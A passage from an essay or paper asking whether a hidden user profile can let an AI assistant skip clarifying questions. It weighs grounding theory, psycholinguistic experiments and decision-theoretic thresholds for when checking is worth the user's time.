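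(*i*) A and B have information that *p* and that *i*.

The *i* at the end refers back to the whole statement, so one short statement replaces the endless list. The objection that nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs therefore applies to Schiffer's definition but not to Lewis's. Clark and Bangerter complain that too many critics of common ground have raised it, and a defender of profiles may also use it to argue that the criterion asks for the impossible.

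Suppose Maya took a personality test at work and scored in the top tenth for conscientiousness. She saw the result, and her employer put it in the assistant's instructions with a note that staff have seen their scores. The assistant therefore has her score and the information that she knows it, but Maya doesn't know that the assistant has it. When it returns the supplier report with the comment "I kept all the footnotes, given how you work," she looks for something in the conversation that "how you work" could refer to. She said earlier that she would be presenting on Thursday, so she concludes that the footnotes are there for the presentation. She has misunderstood the comment, and nothing in it would lead her to ask what it meant.

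As with Ann and Bob's film, adding one more piece of knowledge only moves the problem up a level, to whether the other side knows about it. A colleague tells Maya that the company gives the assistant everyone's scores. She then writes, "You know what I'm like, so do it properly," referring to her conscientiousness. The assistant has no information that she has found out about the scores, so it relies on the conversation to interpret her message. She most likely seems to mean her complaint that the last draft was too long, so the assistant cuts the report in half.

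The assistant could solve this by mentioning the score openly. If Maya replies that it sounds right, both can treat that exchange as the basis for everything on the list. They then share a fact about Maya, but the criterion concerns a different belief, that the assistant has understood "clean up the supplier report" as she meant it. Clark and Schaefer hold that people try to establish this kind of belief for each utterance. Maya and the assistant could agree about every score in her profile and still have no shared view of what she wants done to the report.

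### Why a good guess about the person can be wrong about the question

Clark and Bangerter describe an experiment in which the wording of a question changed how people answered. A student on the Stanford campus showed people a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then the US president, standing beside David Stockman, his budget director. He asked some people, "You know who this man is, don't you?" Of these, 80% answered "Reagan" and the rest asked which man he meant. He asked others, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?" Of these, 20% answered "Stockman", nobody answered "Reagan", and the rest again asked which man he meant.

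Afterwards everyone could identify both men, and everyone rated Reagan as the more familiar to Stanford students. A profile of the listeners and the speaker would have been the same for both questions, and it would have pointed to Reagan both times because he was more familiar. The listeners did better because they noticed that the second question made sense only if the speaker expected the man to be hard to recognize. An assistant reading Maya's message has the same task, and the information it needs is in how she worded the request and what they were doing at the time.

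People who know each other well also have trouble understanding particular utterances. Brennan, Kuhlen and Charoy (2018), in *Discourse and Dialogue*, discuss a recorded conversation in which Amanda asks Brad whether he has got a new job yet. He says he hasn't heard, but she isn't confident that he took the question as she meant it. After some confusion, she asks whether he has heard about his "interview with thingy". Brad understands "thingy", which only somebody who shared a good deal of history with Amanda could do, but that same history hadn't prevented the confusion over her first question.

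These examples make it plausible that information about a person cannot replace evidence about an utterance. They don't show how much people lose without that evidence. If ordinary speakers could manage without replies, as newspaper reporters do, the critic would still be right about the definition of common ground, but the point would matter little in practice.

### The same knowledge with and without interaction

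Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested this in 1989. One person told another, the addressee, how to arrange a set of Tangram figures, while a third, the overhearer, heard the whole conversation and tried to do the same task. Although all three had the same background knowledge, the addressees were more accurate than the overhearers, who could not say "okay", ask a question, or propose a description of their own.

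Lack of time does not seem to explain why the overhearers did worse. A director moves on when the addressee is ready, whether or not an overhearer is, but Catchpole (2006), in *Interaction in dialogue*, notes that Schober and Clark also let some overhearers stop and start the tape as often as they liked, and that this did not seem to help them. In her summary, Schober and Clark attributed the addressees' advantage to collaborating with the speaker, knowing that the speaker understood them, and settling on a way of seeing each figure that suited both partners.

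According to Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, classic accounts hold that overhearers form no conversational common ground because they take no active part. That may be too strong. Overhearers understand more when they listen from the beginning than when they join later, so they evidently pick up some of what the partners have worked out. But a speaker who isn't addressing them has no reason to find out what they missed.

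In Clark's terms, someone who listens to a conversation later is a kind of eavesdropper. An assistant that receives a summary of a user's interview with a different chatbot is in much the same position. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) applies the contrast between addressees and overhearers to training dialogue models, and argues that there are limits to what a model can learn about grounding from records of other people's conversations.

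In a related study by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, speakers worked out descriptions of figures with one partner and then had to use them with another. Their references became less efficient when the new partner had not taken part in the earlier conversation, even if that partner had heard it and seen the figures. This result comes closer to meeting Keysar's standard, since a partner who had heard the conversation and seen the figures had the relevant information and lacked only participation.

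### Building with and without a view of the blocks

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured how the evidence affected time and mistakes. A director had to tell a builder how to assemble ten small models out of large Lego blocks. Each model had six to eight blocks and was designed not to look like anything with a ready name, such as a bridge or a dog. Only the director could see the finished model. The participants were 76 Stanford students who did not know their partners.

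In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's hands and blocks, and in another 14, a low barrier hid them. All 28 pairs could talk freely. In ten more pairs, the director recorded the instructions, and the builder worked from the tape about a week later and could rewind it whenever they wanted.

| | Director could see the blocks | Director could not see the blocks | Director recorded a tape |
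|---|---|---|---|
| Time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 274 seconds to record, then 245 to build |
| Models with an error | 5 of 140 | 7 of 140 | 39 of 100 |

Hiding the blocks from the director slowed the partners down but hardly reduced their accuracy, because they made up for the barrier by talking more, using 450 words per model instead of 213. Builders described what they had done and waited for a "yeah". On the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, this checking took 21% of the time, compared with 5% when the director could see the blocks. In half the trials a second barrier hid the partners' faces, which made no significant difference.

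When directors could see the blocks, much of the evidence came before the builder had committed to a placement. In the 16 video clips that Clark and Krych analyzed, builders spent about 40% of their 332 actions holding a block just above where they thought it should go. Directors treated this as a question and said "yes" or changed the instruction mid-sentence to move the block over by a notch. A director could not have learned from a description of the builder, however detailed, that the block was one notch out at that moment.

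Builders who worked from taped instructions got 12.5% of the blocks wrong, compared with 0.8% when the partners could talk but the director could not see the builder's work. The most accurate pair with a tape did only as well as the least accurate pair who could talk. Clark and Krych also gave the worst set of recorded instructions to a second builder. The first builder had got all ten models wrong, and the second got nine wrong. The fault was evidently in the instructions, and the directors had no way to discover it.

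The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about profiles is that none of them varied what the speakers knew about their partners. They show that people with a given amount of knowledge do much worse when they cannot interact, but not that more knowledge would have failed to help. A director who knew that his builder was an engineer might have used more exact terms. Still, the test with the second builder suggests that most of the trouble came from sentences that fitted more than one arrangement of blocks, and reading about his listener is unlikely to help a director notice this ambiguity in his own sentences.

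Addressees in the experiments could ask questions as well as share beliefs, and asking questions may account for their whole advantage. The results therefore support the claim that people need evidence about the current utterance, but are less informative about whether that evidence has to be mutual.

Catchpole suggests that practice alone may explain why speakers' descriptions get shorter, an effect that researchers have credited to interaction. In one of Catchpole's experiments, speakers repeatedly described Tangram figures to a listener who either could or could not answer. Their descriptions shortened at the same rate in both conditions, although they were shorter from the start when the listener could answer. This conflicts with Krauss and Weinheimer's finding that descriptions shorten less when the listener cannot answer. It also means that short references alone are poor evidence that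 two people have common ground.

### Speakers who start from what they can see

Other research suggests that people pay less attention to common ground than Clark's account implies. In *When Do Speakers Take Into Account Common Ground?* (1996), William Horton and Boaz Keysar had speakers describe a figure so that a partner could recognize it. The speakers could also see a second figure that differed from the first, for example in size, and in some trials the partner could see it too. Calling a circle "small" helps only if the listener can see the bigger one. Speakers with plenty of time made such comparisons more often when their partner could see the second figure. When they had to start speaking quickly, this difference disappeared.

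Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers plan an utterance from their own information and then use common ground to correct it. This seems to support the defender of profiles, because if people routinely talk from private information, it looks unfair to disqualify an assistant for doing the same.

But speakers who begin with their own point of view will make mistakes that somebody has to catch. Horton and Keysar's speakers caught some of them themselves when they had time. In conversation, a puzzled look or a question from the partner can also reveal a mistake, and Clark and Krych's directors changed course mid-sentence in response to such cues. An assistant with a hidden profile is like the speaker who alone can see the second figure, and its "given how you work" is like that speaker's "the small one". Horton and Keysar's finding therefore weakens the idea that people consult mutual knowledge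 before they speak, but it makes the evidence they get afterwards more important. This supports the critic's view that a profile cannot replace that evidence.

### A profile that the user can read and edit

The natural response to the complaint about one-sidedness is to let users see and edit their profiles. This can work, as it did with Maya's entry about purchasing, provided the assistant has some sign that the user has seen the profile, such as an edit.

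Even so, the user and the assistant can have different versions of the profile. Suppose Maya starts a conversation on her laptop, and the assistant loads her profile. While the conversation is still open, she uses her phone to change "prefers detailed drafts" to "prefers short drafts". She assumes the assistant is using the new version, but it still has the old one. This is the same problem as in the example of Ann and Bob, where the early and late editions of the newspaper have different film listings.

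Profile entries are also words, and people can misread them. "High conscientiousness" might lead an assistant to double-check every figure in a report. Maya might take the same entry to mean that she meets deadlines. She can edit entries she finds wrong, but she might leave this one alone because it looks right to her. Both sides can see the entry, but they don't agree on what it implies for her work.

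The best case for an editable profile is an entry that defines a phrase the user often uses. Suppose she writes, "When I say 'clean up', I mean correct the spelling and change nothing else." This resembles what Lewis called a convention. As Clark and Bangerter explain it, a convention is a partly arbitrary regularity that a community uses to solve a recurring coordination problem, and that its members treat as common ground. One user and one assistant make a very small community, but a convention between them could work the same way. The assistant would have a strong reason to choose one reading of her request, and she would know why it chose that reading.

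Some doubt would remain about the request itself. Maya might have forgotten the entry, or be using the phrase loosely because she is in a hurry. There may be two supplier reports. The assistant may have overlooked the entry, which she cannot learn by reading her own settings. She therefore still needs a sign of how it interpreted the request this time. For a task as harmless as correcting spelling, one line saying "I corrected the spelling and left everything else alone" would be enough. The argument against profiles survives this reply, but in a much less demanding form. One-sidedness is no longer a valid objection to the profile, and routine requests need very little beyond it.

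### Whether the criterion can apply to a language model

A different reply is that the criterion requires beliefs, which a language model may not have. If it has none, no conversation with an assistant could meet the criterion. A paraphrase or a clarifying question would then fail for the same reason as a profile, so the argument would count against the critic's position as much as the defender's and would not show a problem specific to profiles.

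Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, asserts that language models have no stable representation of common ground, and that a reliable system needs an explicit one, built with symbolic methods or ordinary software engineering instead of a neural network. Worden rules out neural networks because nobody can give a manageable theory of how billions of connection weights produce an answer, so nobody can prove in general how the system will behave. This is a serious point about safety guarantees, but it does not establish that a model fails to keep track of what it and a user have settled, which one could check by watching what the model does.

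The critic can avoid the dispute about beliefs by restating the criterion in terms of what each party's behavior is sensitive to. Clark and Bangerter's definition already leaves some room for this, since it speaks of "having information", which for them includes assuming, seeing and hearing as well as knowing. On a functional version, a request meets the criterion when three conditions hold well enough for the purpose:

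- If the user had meant something else by it, the assistant would have acted differently or asked.
- If the assistant had taken it differently, the user would have been able to notice in time and would have objected.
- If the user had objected, the assistant would have changed course.

Brennan's example of Don's lost file fails the second condition because the system would have been just as silent if it had done what he intended, so he had no way to notice that it hadn't. Clark and Krych's builders met all three conditions when they held a block over the model and waited.

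A profile alone does not meet the first condition. Maya's profile can make an assistant respond differently to her than to a colleague with other scores. But the profile is the same on Monday, when she says "clean up" to mean correcting the spelling, and on Wednesday, when she means removing the prices, so the assistant can only tell the two requests apart using information from the occasion. The profile does not help with the second condition either, because Maya cannot learn from it how the assistant understood her words.

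One could object that this version is too easy to satisfy. An online order form that repeats the order and waits for the customer to press "confirm" would meet it, and few people would say they share common ground with a form. Anyone who objects to the term "common ground" can follow Brennan and say "shared context" instead. Maya wants the prices out of the report before the suppliers see it, whichever term is used. She can also wrongly believe that the assistant has understood her, whether or not the assistant has beliefs of its own.

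Restating the criterion changes which complaint matters most. Under the functional version, Maya's ignorance of her profile matters only when it stops her from noticing a misreading, as it did with the footnotes. The profile's age is a more lasting problem, because a record made before her request cannot depend on what she meant by it.

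## The view that a profile reduces the evidence needed

On the intermediate view, a profile only has to make some readings of Maya's request more likely than others. It was made before the request, so it cannot show what she meant, but it gives the assistant a first estimate. The better that estimate is, the less often checking with her is worth her time.

People already treat their guesses about a listener in roughly this way. Clark and Brennan point out that when speakers know too little about a listener, they say something tentative and let the listener correct it. In one recorded conversation, a speaker unsure of a name says "a man called Annegra?" and pauses. The partner says "Yeah, Allegra", and the speaker repeats the correct name and finishes the sentence. Somebody who already knew the name would not have needed the pause. The intermediate view expects a profile to have a similar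 effect, making checks smaller in most cases and unnecessary in some.

### Guessing what other people know

In *Coordination of Knowledge in Communication* (1992), Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss measured how accurate such guesses are and how speakers use them. *I Know What You Know* (Lau, Chiu and Hong, 2001) describes the experiments in detail. Columbia undergraduates looked at pictures of 15 American public figures, including Woody Allen and George Bush, and estimated how many of their fellow students could name each one. The actual figures ranged from 0% to 93%, and the average estimates correlated strongly with them (r = 0.95).

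In a second experiment, one student described each public figure so that a partner could pick out the picture. Fussell and Krauss analyzed what the speaker said first, before the partner replied. Speakers said less about people they could expect their partner to recognize, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.28). They often gave little more than a name, even for somebody obscure. The correlation was stronger when speakers described everyday objects (r = −0.66). Fussell and Krauss suggested that speakers who can hear their partner's reaction rely less on their prior estimate and use that reaction to repair the description.

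Lau and colleagues offer a different explanation. People who know a name overestimate how many others know it, so a speaker may give only the name because he thinks it is enough. To see what speakers do without feedback, they had 19 students in Hong Kong record descriptions of 30 landmarks for a listener who could not answer. The students gave longer descriptions of landmarks that fewer people were likely to know (r = −0.68), and four other people later used the descriptions to pick the right picture 93% of the time. Speakers can evidently make themselves understood just by estimating what the listener knows when the listener has a similar background and only has to choose among 30 pictures.

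In the same study, a separate group of 98 students ranked the landmarks almost perfectly by how well known they were, but overestimated the percentages. On average, they thought 40% of their classmates would know a landmark, when only 27% could name it. Some of the gap may come from people who know a place but not its name. Students who could name the Guia Lighthouse in Macau guessed that 51% of their classmates would know it, and students who couldn't name it guessed 29%. The true figure was 12%. An assistant deciding whether to check needs an accurate percentage, which a good ranking does not guarantee.

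### Traum's states of grounding

Clark and Schaefer's account of presentation and acceptance is hard to use in a system that has to decide what to do next. Traum gives the example of a speaker who says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges". Clark and Schaefer count one contribution if the partner says "ok" only at the end, but two if the partner also says "ok" in the middle, so nobody can tell after the first sentence how many there will be.

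Traum's computational theory labels each utterance by what it does for grounding. A speaker can initiate a unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, ask for a repair, ask for an acknowledgment, or cancel it. Each act changes the unit's state. After "Move the boxcar to Corning", the unit needs an acknowledgment, and "ok" makes it grounded. If the reply is "To where?", the first speaker has to repair the unit. A later repair can also reopen a grounded unit, so the "grounded" label is only the system's best guess so far.

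In this model, only an acknowledgment can ground a unit, so a profile cannot. But the model lets the designer decide which content needs an acknowledgment and which the system may take for granted, and a profile could affect that decision. Traum later proposed that a grounding act is more useful when grounding the content matters more and when the act would add more to the grounding already achieved. It is less useful when it takes more effort, including any repairs that may follow, or when the turn could be better used for something else.

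Traum also notes that "well enough" combines two things: how much grounding is enough and how important it is to reach that amount. Maya's rough draft and her email to suppliers may differ only in how important it is to reach it.

### The Bayesian Receptionist

Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, replaced the choice between grounded and ungrounded with probabilities. Their prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled requests typical of a front desk at Microsoft. It calculated how likely each possible user goal was and acted if the most likely one passed a threshold based on benefits and drawbacks. Otherwise it asked the user to confirm that goal or, if it was less sure, tried to find out more. They cite Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for the derivation of the threshold.

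In one demonstration, a user says, "I uh … I need … how do I get to building 25?" The system rates a shuttle as the most likely goal, with directions close behind, but neither passes the threshold. It also calculates that it may have misheard, so it tells the user this and asks whether they want directions. Horvitz and Paek (2000), in *Grounding Criterion*, present decision theory as an explicit method for working out the criterion. On this approach, people have understood each other well enough once the burden of further checking would outweigh its likely benefit.

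Paek and Horvitz gave each further question about the same request a higher penalty than the last. They also surveyed 104 people, who preferred a receptionist to say "can you repeat that?" rather than ask for more information. They therefore suggested that a system that had failed to understand might do better to pretend it had misheard. That might annoy people less, but it would give them false evidence about what had gone wrong.

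The Receptionist also used evidence from before the visitor spoke, such as appearance and path of approach. A profile can enter the calculation in the same way:

P(reading | request, profile) ∝ P(request | reading, profile) × P(reading | profile)

The last term is what the assistant would expect this user to want before seeing the message, and the term before it accounts for her wording. Suppose the assistant would be 90% sure of its reading without a profile, which is odds of 9 to 1. To be 97% sure, it needs odds of about 32 to 1, so the profile has to favor that reading over the alternatives by a factor of about 3.6. If people who mean "correct the spelling" and people who mean "remove the prices" are equally conscientious, Maya's conscientiousness score has a factor of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

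### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier comparison for Maya assumed that a question always settles the matter. A more general rule allows for checks that fail. Let *p* now be the probability that the assistant has understood the request (earlier it was the probability of error). Let *L* be the time Maya loses to a misunderstanding, *c* the time a check takes her, and *d* the share of misunderstandings that the check catches.

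Without a check, her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With one, she pays *c* every time and still suffers the misunderstandings that the check misses, so her expected loss is *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is better when

(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*

which means whenever *p* is below the threshold

*p*\* = 1 − *c*/(*dL*).

Suppose a question takes Maya 20 seconds and catches 80% of misunderstandings. If a misunderstanding would take her ten minutes to fix, the threshold for going ahead without asking is 1 − 20/480, or 0.958. An assistant that is 90% sure should ask, and one that is 97% sure because of a profile should go ahead. If a misunderstanding would take two hours to fix because she has to contact every supplier, the threshold rises to 0.9965, and both assistants should ask.

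| Loss from a misunderstanding | Probability of having understood | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 0.90 | 60 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 600 seconds | 0.97 | 18 seconds | 23.6 seconds |
| 7,200 seconds | 0.90 | 720 seconds | 164 seconds |
| 7,200 seconds | 0.97 | 216 seconds | 63.2 seconds |

An accurate profile helps in both cases, but it saves more time when the assistant still has to ask. With ten minutes at stake, it reduces the expected loss from 32 seconds to 18, partly by making the question unnecessary. With two hours at stake, it reduces the loss from 164 seconds to about 63. Maya still has to answer the question, but fewer misunderstandings arise, so fewer go uncaught. This assumes that the question still catches 80% of them. If the profile removes the obvious misreadings and leaves the subtle ones, the saving will be smaller.

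### When the assistant is too sure

Suppose the profile makes the assistant 97% sure when it is right only 90% of the time. When a mistake would waste ten minutes, it goes ahead without asking, and Maya loses an average of 60 seconds per request. Asking would have reduced that to 32 seconds, so the assistant's overconfidence wastes 28 seconds of her time per request.

Skipping the question saves the user only 5.6 seconds when the assistant's confidence is justified, and loses her five times as much when it is mistaken. Suppose the assistant's guess is right 97% of the time with some profiles but only 90% with others, and the assistant cannot tell them apart. It should then skip the question only if more than five in six profiles are of the better kind. Whether real profiles are that good would have to be measured.

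An error about the stakes can waste even more time. If the assistant is right to be 97% sure but thinks that ten minutes are at stake when it is two hours, it will go ahead when it should have asked. Maya loses about 153 seconds on average as a result. Her profile is unlikely to help, because it doesn't show who will read this report.

User corrections could eventually reveal that an assistant is overconfident. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013) describes a version of its architecture that keeps a record of the conversation. If the system keeps reporting high confidence and the user keeps correcting it, it becomes less likely to assume a goal in the same circumstances. This works only if users correct the system, and an assistant that skips the question and produces a plausible document may receive no correction. Its estimate that it is right 97% of the time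 would then stay the same.

A designer can also test a model's confidence in advance on cases with known answers. Allen Ren and colleagues did this in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), where a language model planned a robot's actions and the robot asked a person for help when more than one action remained plausible. The researchers used example tasks to calibrate what counted as plausible, which gave a statistical guarantee of how often the robot would complete its task. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples. A designer who applies this method to profiles would therefore need to test the assistant on people similar to those whose profiles it will use.

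### Whether users correct what they see

The 80% figure for *d* is only an illustration, and the true share depends on the kind of check. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, estimated several such quantities from conversations with HIGGINS, a Swedish navigation system. Sixteen people asked it for directions in a virtual city, and it worked out where they were from what they said they could see.

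When the system was unsure whether someone had said "a red building", it could ask, "A red building?" It could also work its interpretation into the next question, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?" The second method is quicker because the user has to object only if the system is wrong. But users failed to correct 82% of the misunderstandings that the system displayed this way, which makes *d* just 0.18. When the system asked directly, users failed to confirm a third of the correct interpretations. Skantze thinks the synthetic speech may be part of the reason, because users often didn't recognize what these short phrases were for. A complete written sentence might work better.

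Skantze measured costs in syllables, because the total number of syllables in a conversation best predicted user satisfaction. The confidence needed to accept something without checking it depended heavily on the stakes. The percentages below follow from the study's cost formulas and estimates.

| What the user said | Cost of a misunderstanding | Accept without checking above |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 syllables | 71% |
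| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 syllables | 83% |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 syllables | 96% |

The system should never ask the user to confirm the remark about the two-storey building. If it is less than 71% sure of the remark, it should ignore it and wait for something more useful. A mistaken destination could send the user across the city, so the system should accept a destination without checking only when it is almost certain. Skantze had not yet tested a system that used these thresholds, and using them would change the kind of conversation they were derived from. Still, the thresholds differ too much for a single level of confidence to suit every request, with or without a profile.

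### Which question to ask

The rule treats a check as a single option, but an assistant can usually choose among several questions. Paek and Horvitz compared such questions in the Receptionist using value-of-information analysis. For each question, the system estimates how well its best action would turn out after each possible answer. It then averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, and compares the result with acting at once.

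Suppose the assistant gives a 60% chance that Maya wants the spelling corrected, 30% that she wants a shorter report, and 10% that she wants the prices removed. She would lose two hours if the assistant left the prices in when she wanted them out, and three minutes if it made any other mistake. If the assistant cannot ask, it should remove the prices, even though she is least likely to want that, because her expected loss is then 162 seconds, compared with 774 if it corrects the spelling. Not counting the time she spends answering, asking whether she wants the prices removed reduces the expected loss to 54 seconds, while asking whether she wants a shorter report reduces it only to 108.

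An assistant that tried only to reduce its uncertainty would ask about length, because a 30–70 split is harder to predict than a 10–90 split. But asking about prices is twice as useful, because the answer is more likely to prevent a serious mistake.

Some recent methods for language models focus on uncertainty. In *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi estimated how much a user's possible intentions varied to decide which cases needed clarification. When their system could ask about only 10% of cases, asking improved performance twice as much as it did when cases were chosen at random. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), Katarzyna Kobalczyk and colleagues had models choose the questions that would tell them most about what the task required. Both methods help a model find requests that could mean several things, but an assistant also needs to estimate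 how serious each mistake would be, as Maya's prices show.

Most such calculations cover only the next question. But if Maya explains today what she means by "clean up", the answer may also help next week, so a question can be worth more than it saves on the current request. This favors asking early in a working relationship, when the profile contains little and the answers will be useful longest.

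### Assumptions the user never sees

Under this rule, the assistant may go ahead without asking even when the grounding criterion is unmet. Maya cannot see the probability *p*, so she cannot tell whether the assistant was 97% or 60% sure, or whether it relied on a profile. She may save time on average, but she cannot correct an assumption she doesn't know about. She may not be able to spot it in the finished report either, for instance if the assistant leaves out a table because it thinks experienced buyers don't need one.

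The assistant can instead state its assumption, as the speaker did with "Annegra?". It might write, "I've only corrected the spelling, and the prices are still in." Suppose Maya takes four seconds to read this and a misunderstanding would waste ten minutes. If the assistant is 97% sure, then by the same rule the sentence is worth including if she would catch more than about 22% of wrong assumptions. HIGGINS users caught 18%, which is below that threshold, so even a sentence this short has to make the assumption clear enough for her to notice that she can correct it.

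## How well a profile predicts what a person understands or wants

Whether an assistant can safely use a profile to ask people fewer questions depends on how accurate the profile is, which researchers can measure. The closest experiments studied how profiles affect the answers people receive. Psychologists gave human experts profiles of the people they were advising, then measured how much those people learned and how many questions they had to ask.

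### Computer experts with a profile of their clients

Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004), in *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, paired 60 computer science students (the experts) with 60 students of psychology and the humanities (the laypeople). Each pair exchanged typed messages from separate rooms. The laypeople sent the experts six prepared questions, such as why a printer printed only one frame of a web page, and could write back as often as they wanted. Before and after the conversation, the laypeople wrote answers to the six questions, which raters scored from 0 to 3.

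A third of the experts saw a small panel above the conversation. It rated the layperson's general knowledge of computers and of the internet, and their understanding of two technical terms relevant to the current question. For a question about a browser's security warning, the terms were "trusted zone" and "applet". The ratings came from tests the layperson had just taken. Another third had no panel, and the rest saw a panel with the results of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

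| | Layperson's own profile | No profile | Somebody else's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in knowledge (maximum 3) | 1.52 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Follow-up questions in the whole session | 2.15 | 4.35 | 4.70 |
| Follow-up questions about something the layperson had not understood | 1.75 | 3.80 | 3.85 |

An accurate profile halved the number of follow-up questions, but laypeople whose expert had one still asked roughly two each, mostly because they had not understood something. Their final answers averaged 1.97 points, where raters gave 2 points for a "roughly correct" answer, so the explanations left a good deal unclear even when nobody asked a question.

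The difference in learning is probably smaller than the difference in gains. The group with accurate profiles happened to know the least at the start, though not significantly less than the others. It scored 0.31 points higher than the group without profiles on the final test, but its gain was 0.53 points larger.

In the marketing experiment by Kelley and colleagues, a stranger's profile worked about as well as the user's own, but in this experiment it was no better than having none. If the panel had helped merely by reminding experts that they were writing for a beginner, anybody's results would have worked, so the experts evidently used the information about the particular person. The researchers reached the same conclusion from a version of the experiment with 80 pairs. It is less clear that a stranger's profile does harm, because the group given one differed only slightly from the group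 without profiles.

The researchers deliberately gave the laypeople no reason to connect the tests they had taken with the conversation that followed, so that people who thought they had done badly would not behave differently with the expert. The panel was therefore as one-sided as Maya's profile, and it still made the explanations easier to follow. A profile can evidently reduce the number of questions people need to ask even if they don't know it exists, though a critic can fairly say that the experts were only guessing better.

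An earlier experiment by Nückles and Stürz, which Wittwer and colleagues summarize, used people's ratings of their own computer knowledge instead of test results. These ratings also halved the number of times that laypeople wrote back. This is encouraging for designers of assistants, who can easily ask users on a settings page how much they know about a subject but can hardly give them an exam.

### What happens when the profile is wrong

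Wittwer (2005), in *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*, describes a second experiment, which the group published in 2008. It used the same six questions with 45 new pairs. All the laypeople had middling scores on the knowledge tests, so the researchers could either overstate or understate their knowledge. One group of experts saw the true ratings on a six-point scale. The researchers raised the ratings by two points for the second group and lowered them by two points for the third.

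| | Accurate profile | Profile too high | Profile too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in knowledge (maximum 18) | 8.47 | 6.23 | 6.37 |
| Follow-up questions | 1.40 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Questions about something not understood | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| Requests for further information | 0.73 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Technical terms in the expert's explanations | 15.6 | 19.9 | 11.1 |

The experts relied on the panel. They used the most technical terms when the panel overstated the layperson's knowledge and the fewest when the panel understated it. Either mistake reduced the layperson's learning by about a quarter.

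Laypeople could write to the expert without limit to clear up a poor explanation. Those whose experts had a wrong profile asked at least twice as many questions but still learned less. Wittwer suggests that the effort of typing may have kept them from asking enough.

An expert watching for signs of confusion would also have found it much harder to notice that explanations were too simple than that they were too difficult. People who received explanations that were too difficult asked far more questions about what they had not understood. People who received explanations that were too simple asked hardly more of these questions than people with an accurate profile. They did ask for further information more often, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

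An assistant that underestimates Maya could have the same problem. If it explains what a framework agreement is, she will understand every word and have nothing to correct. She may never find out that it left out a more useful point about the supplier's terms to make room for the definition. Her acknowledgment would be evidence that she understood the answer, but not that it suited her.

The second experiment had no group without profiles, so it cannot show whether a profile that is wrong by two points is worse than none. The results do show that the benefit of a profile depends on whether it is right about the individual user, and that users' questions don't reliably reveal when it is wrong.

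### How well tutors judge their students

Research on tutoring gives reason to doubt that an expert who pays attention during a conversation can manage without a profile or correct a wrong one. Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) compared what tutors believed their students understood about biology with what the students did understand. The tutors had been teaching these students one to one and could question them throughout. According to Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2006), in *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, the tutors overestimated how much correct knowledge their students had and underestimated how much of what the students believed was wrong.

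Wittwer attributes this to the tutors seeing the subject from their own point of view. If a student gives a vague answer that could come from somebody who understands, a tutor who knows the right answer can easily fill in the rest. Expertise does not always lead to overestimates, though. Wittwer also cites work by Bromme, Rambow and Nückles in which computer experts underestimated how many laypeople knew common technical terms.

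Interaction therefore does not guarantee an accurate judgment, so conversation may not always beat a profile. But in a 1981 study by Alty and Coombs of face-to-face computer advice, advisers rarely tried to find out what their clients knew or checked whether they had understood. Putnam found in 1987 that tutors seldom diagnosed what their students understood and mostly worked through the material in a standard order. Because these advisers and tutors seldom looked for evidence, their mistakes don't show what they would have believed if they had looked.

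Nückles and colleagues tested whether a profile could help untrained tutors. They paired 30 advanced psychology students, as tutors, with 30 first-year students and had each pair discuss depression and phobias by typing. Half the tutors saw a panel showing their student's knowledge of clinical psychology, the theory under discussion and two relevant concepts.

Both groups of students learned the definitions equally well, but students whose tutors had the panel were better at applying the theories to new cases, such as explaining how a woman had developed a fear of flying. They also made fewer mistakes about what the theories claimed. When the researchers excluded one extreme case from each group, these students had asked fewer follow-up questions as well. The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only 15 pairs. The pattern is plausible, however, because a student can memorize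 a definition from an explanation pitched at the wrong level but will struggle to use it.

So an accurate knowledge profile gave tutors information they did not pick up from the conversation, but this does not show that a profile works better than carefully checking what the student understands. A tutor who asked the student to explain a phobia in her own words might have learned everything in the panel, and also which part of the last explanation the student had misunderstood.

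Each of these experiments used a very specific knowledge profile. The experts learned whether the layperson knew the word "applet", but not whether he was extraverted or conscientious, so the results cannot be carried over to personality scores.

### Why a trait predicts a single choice poorly

If a profile shows that a user doesn't know what an applet is, the assistant can predict directly that he will have trouble understanding a sentence about applets. Maya's conscientiousness is a much less direct guide to how she wants her supplier report edited, because the assistant has to assume that conscientious people tend to want thorough edits, that Maya is typical of them, and that today is a typical day for her.

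Suppose that the correlation between people's conscientiousness and how thorough an edit they want on a given occasion is 0.2. This figure is only an illustration, and the true one will depend on the trait and the choice. The share of the variance that a predictor explains is the square of the correlation:

0.2² = 0.04

The score therefore explains 4% of the variance in what people want. The remaining 96% comes from other factors, such as the deadline, the reader and the state of the draft. If an assistant uses the score to estimate how thorough an edit somebody wants, its typical error shrinks by only about 2%, because √0.96 is about 0.98.

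If the trait and the preference are both normally distributed, somebody who is above average in conscientiousness has a 56% chance of wanting a more thorough edit than the average person, compared with 50% for somebody chosen at random. For people in the top tenth, like Maya in the earlier example, the chance is about 64%, so about 36 in 100 of them would want a *less* thorough edit than average.

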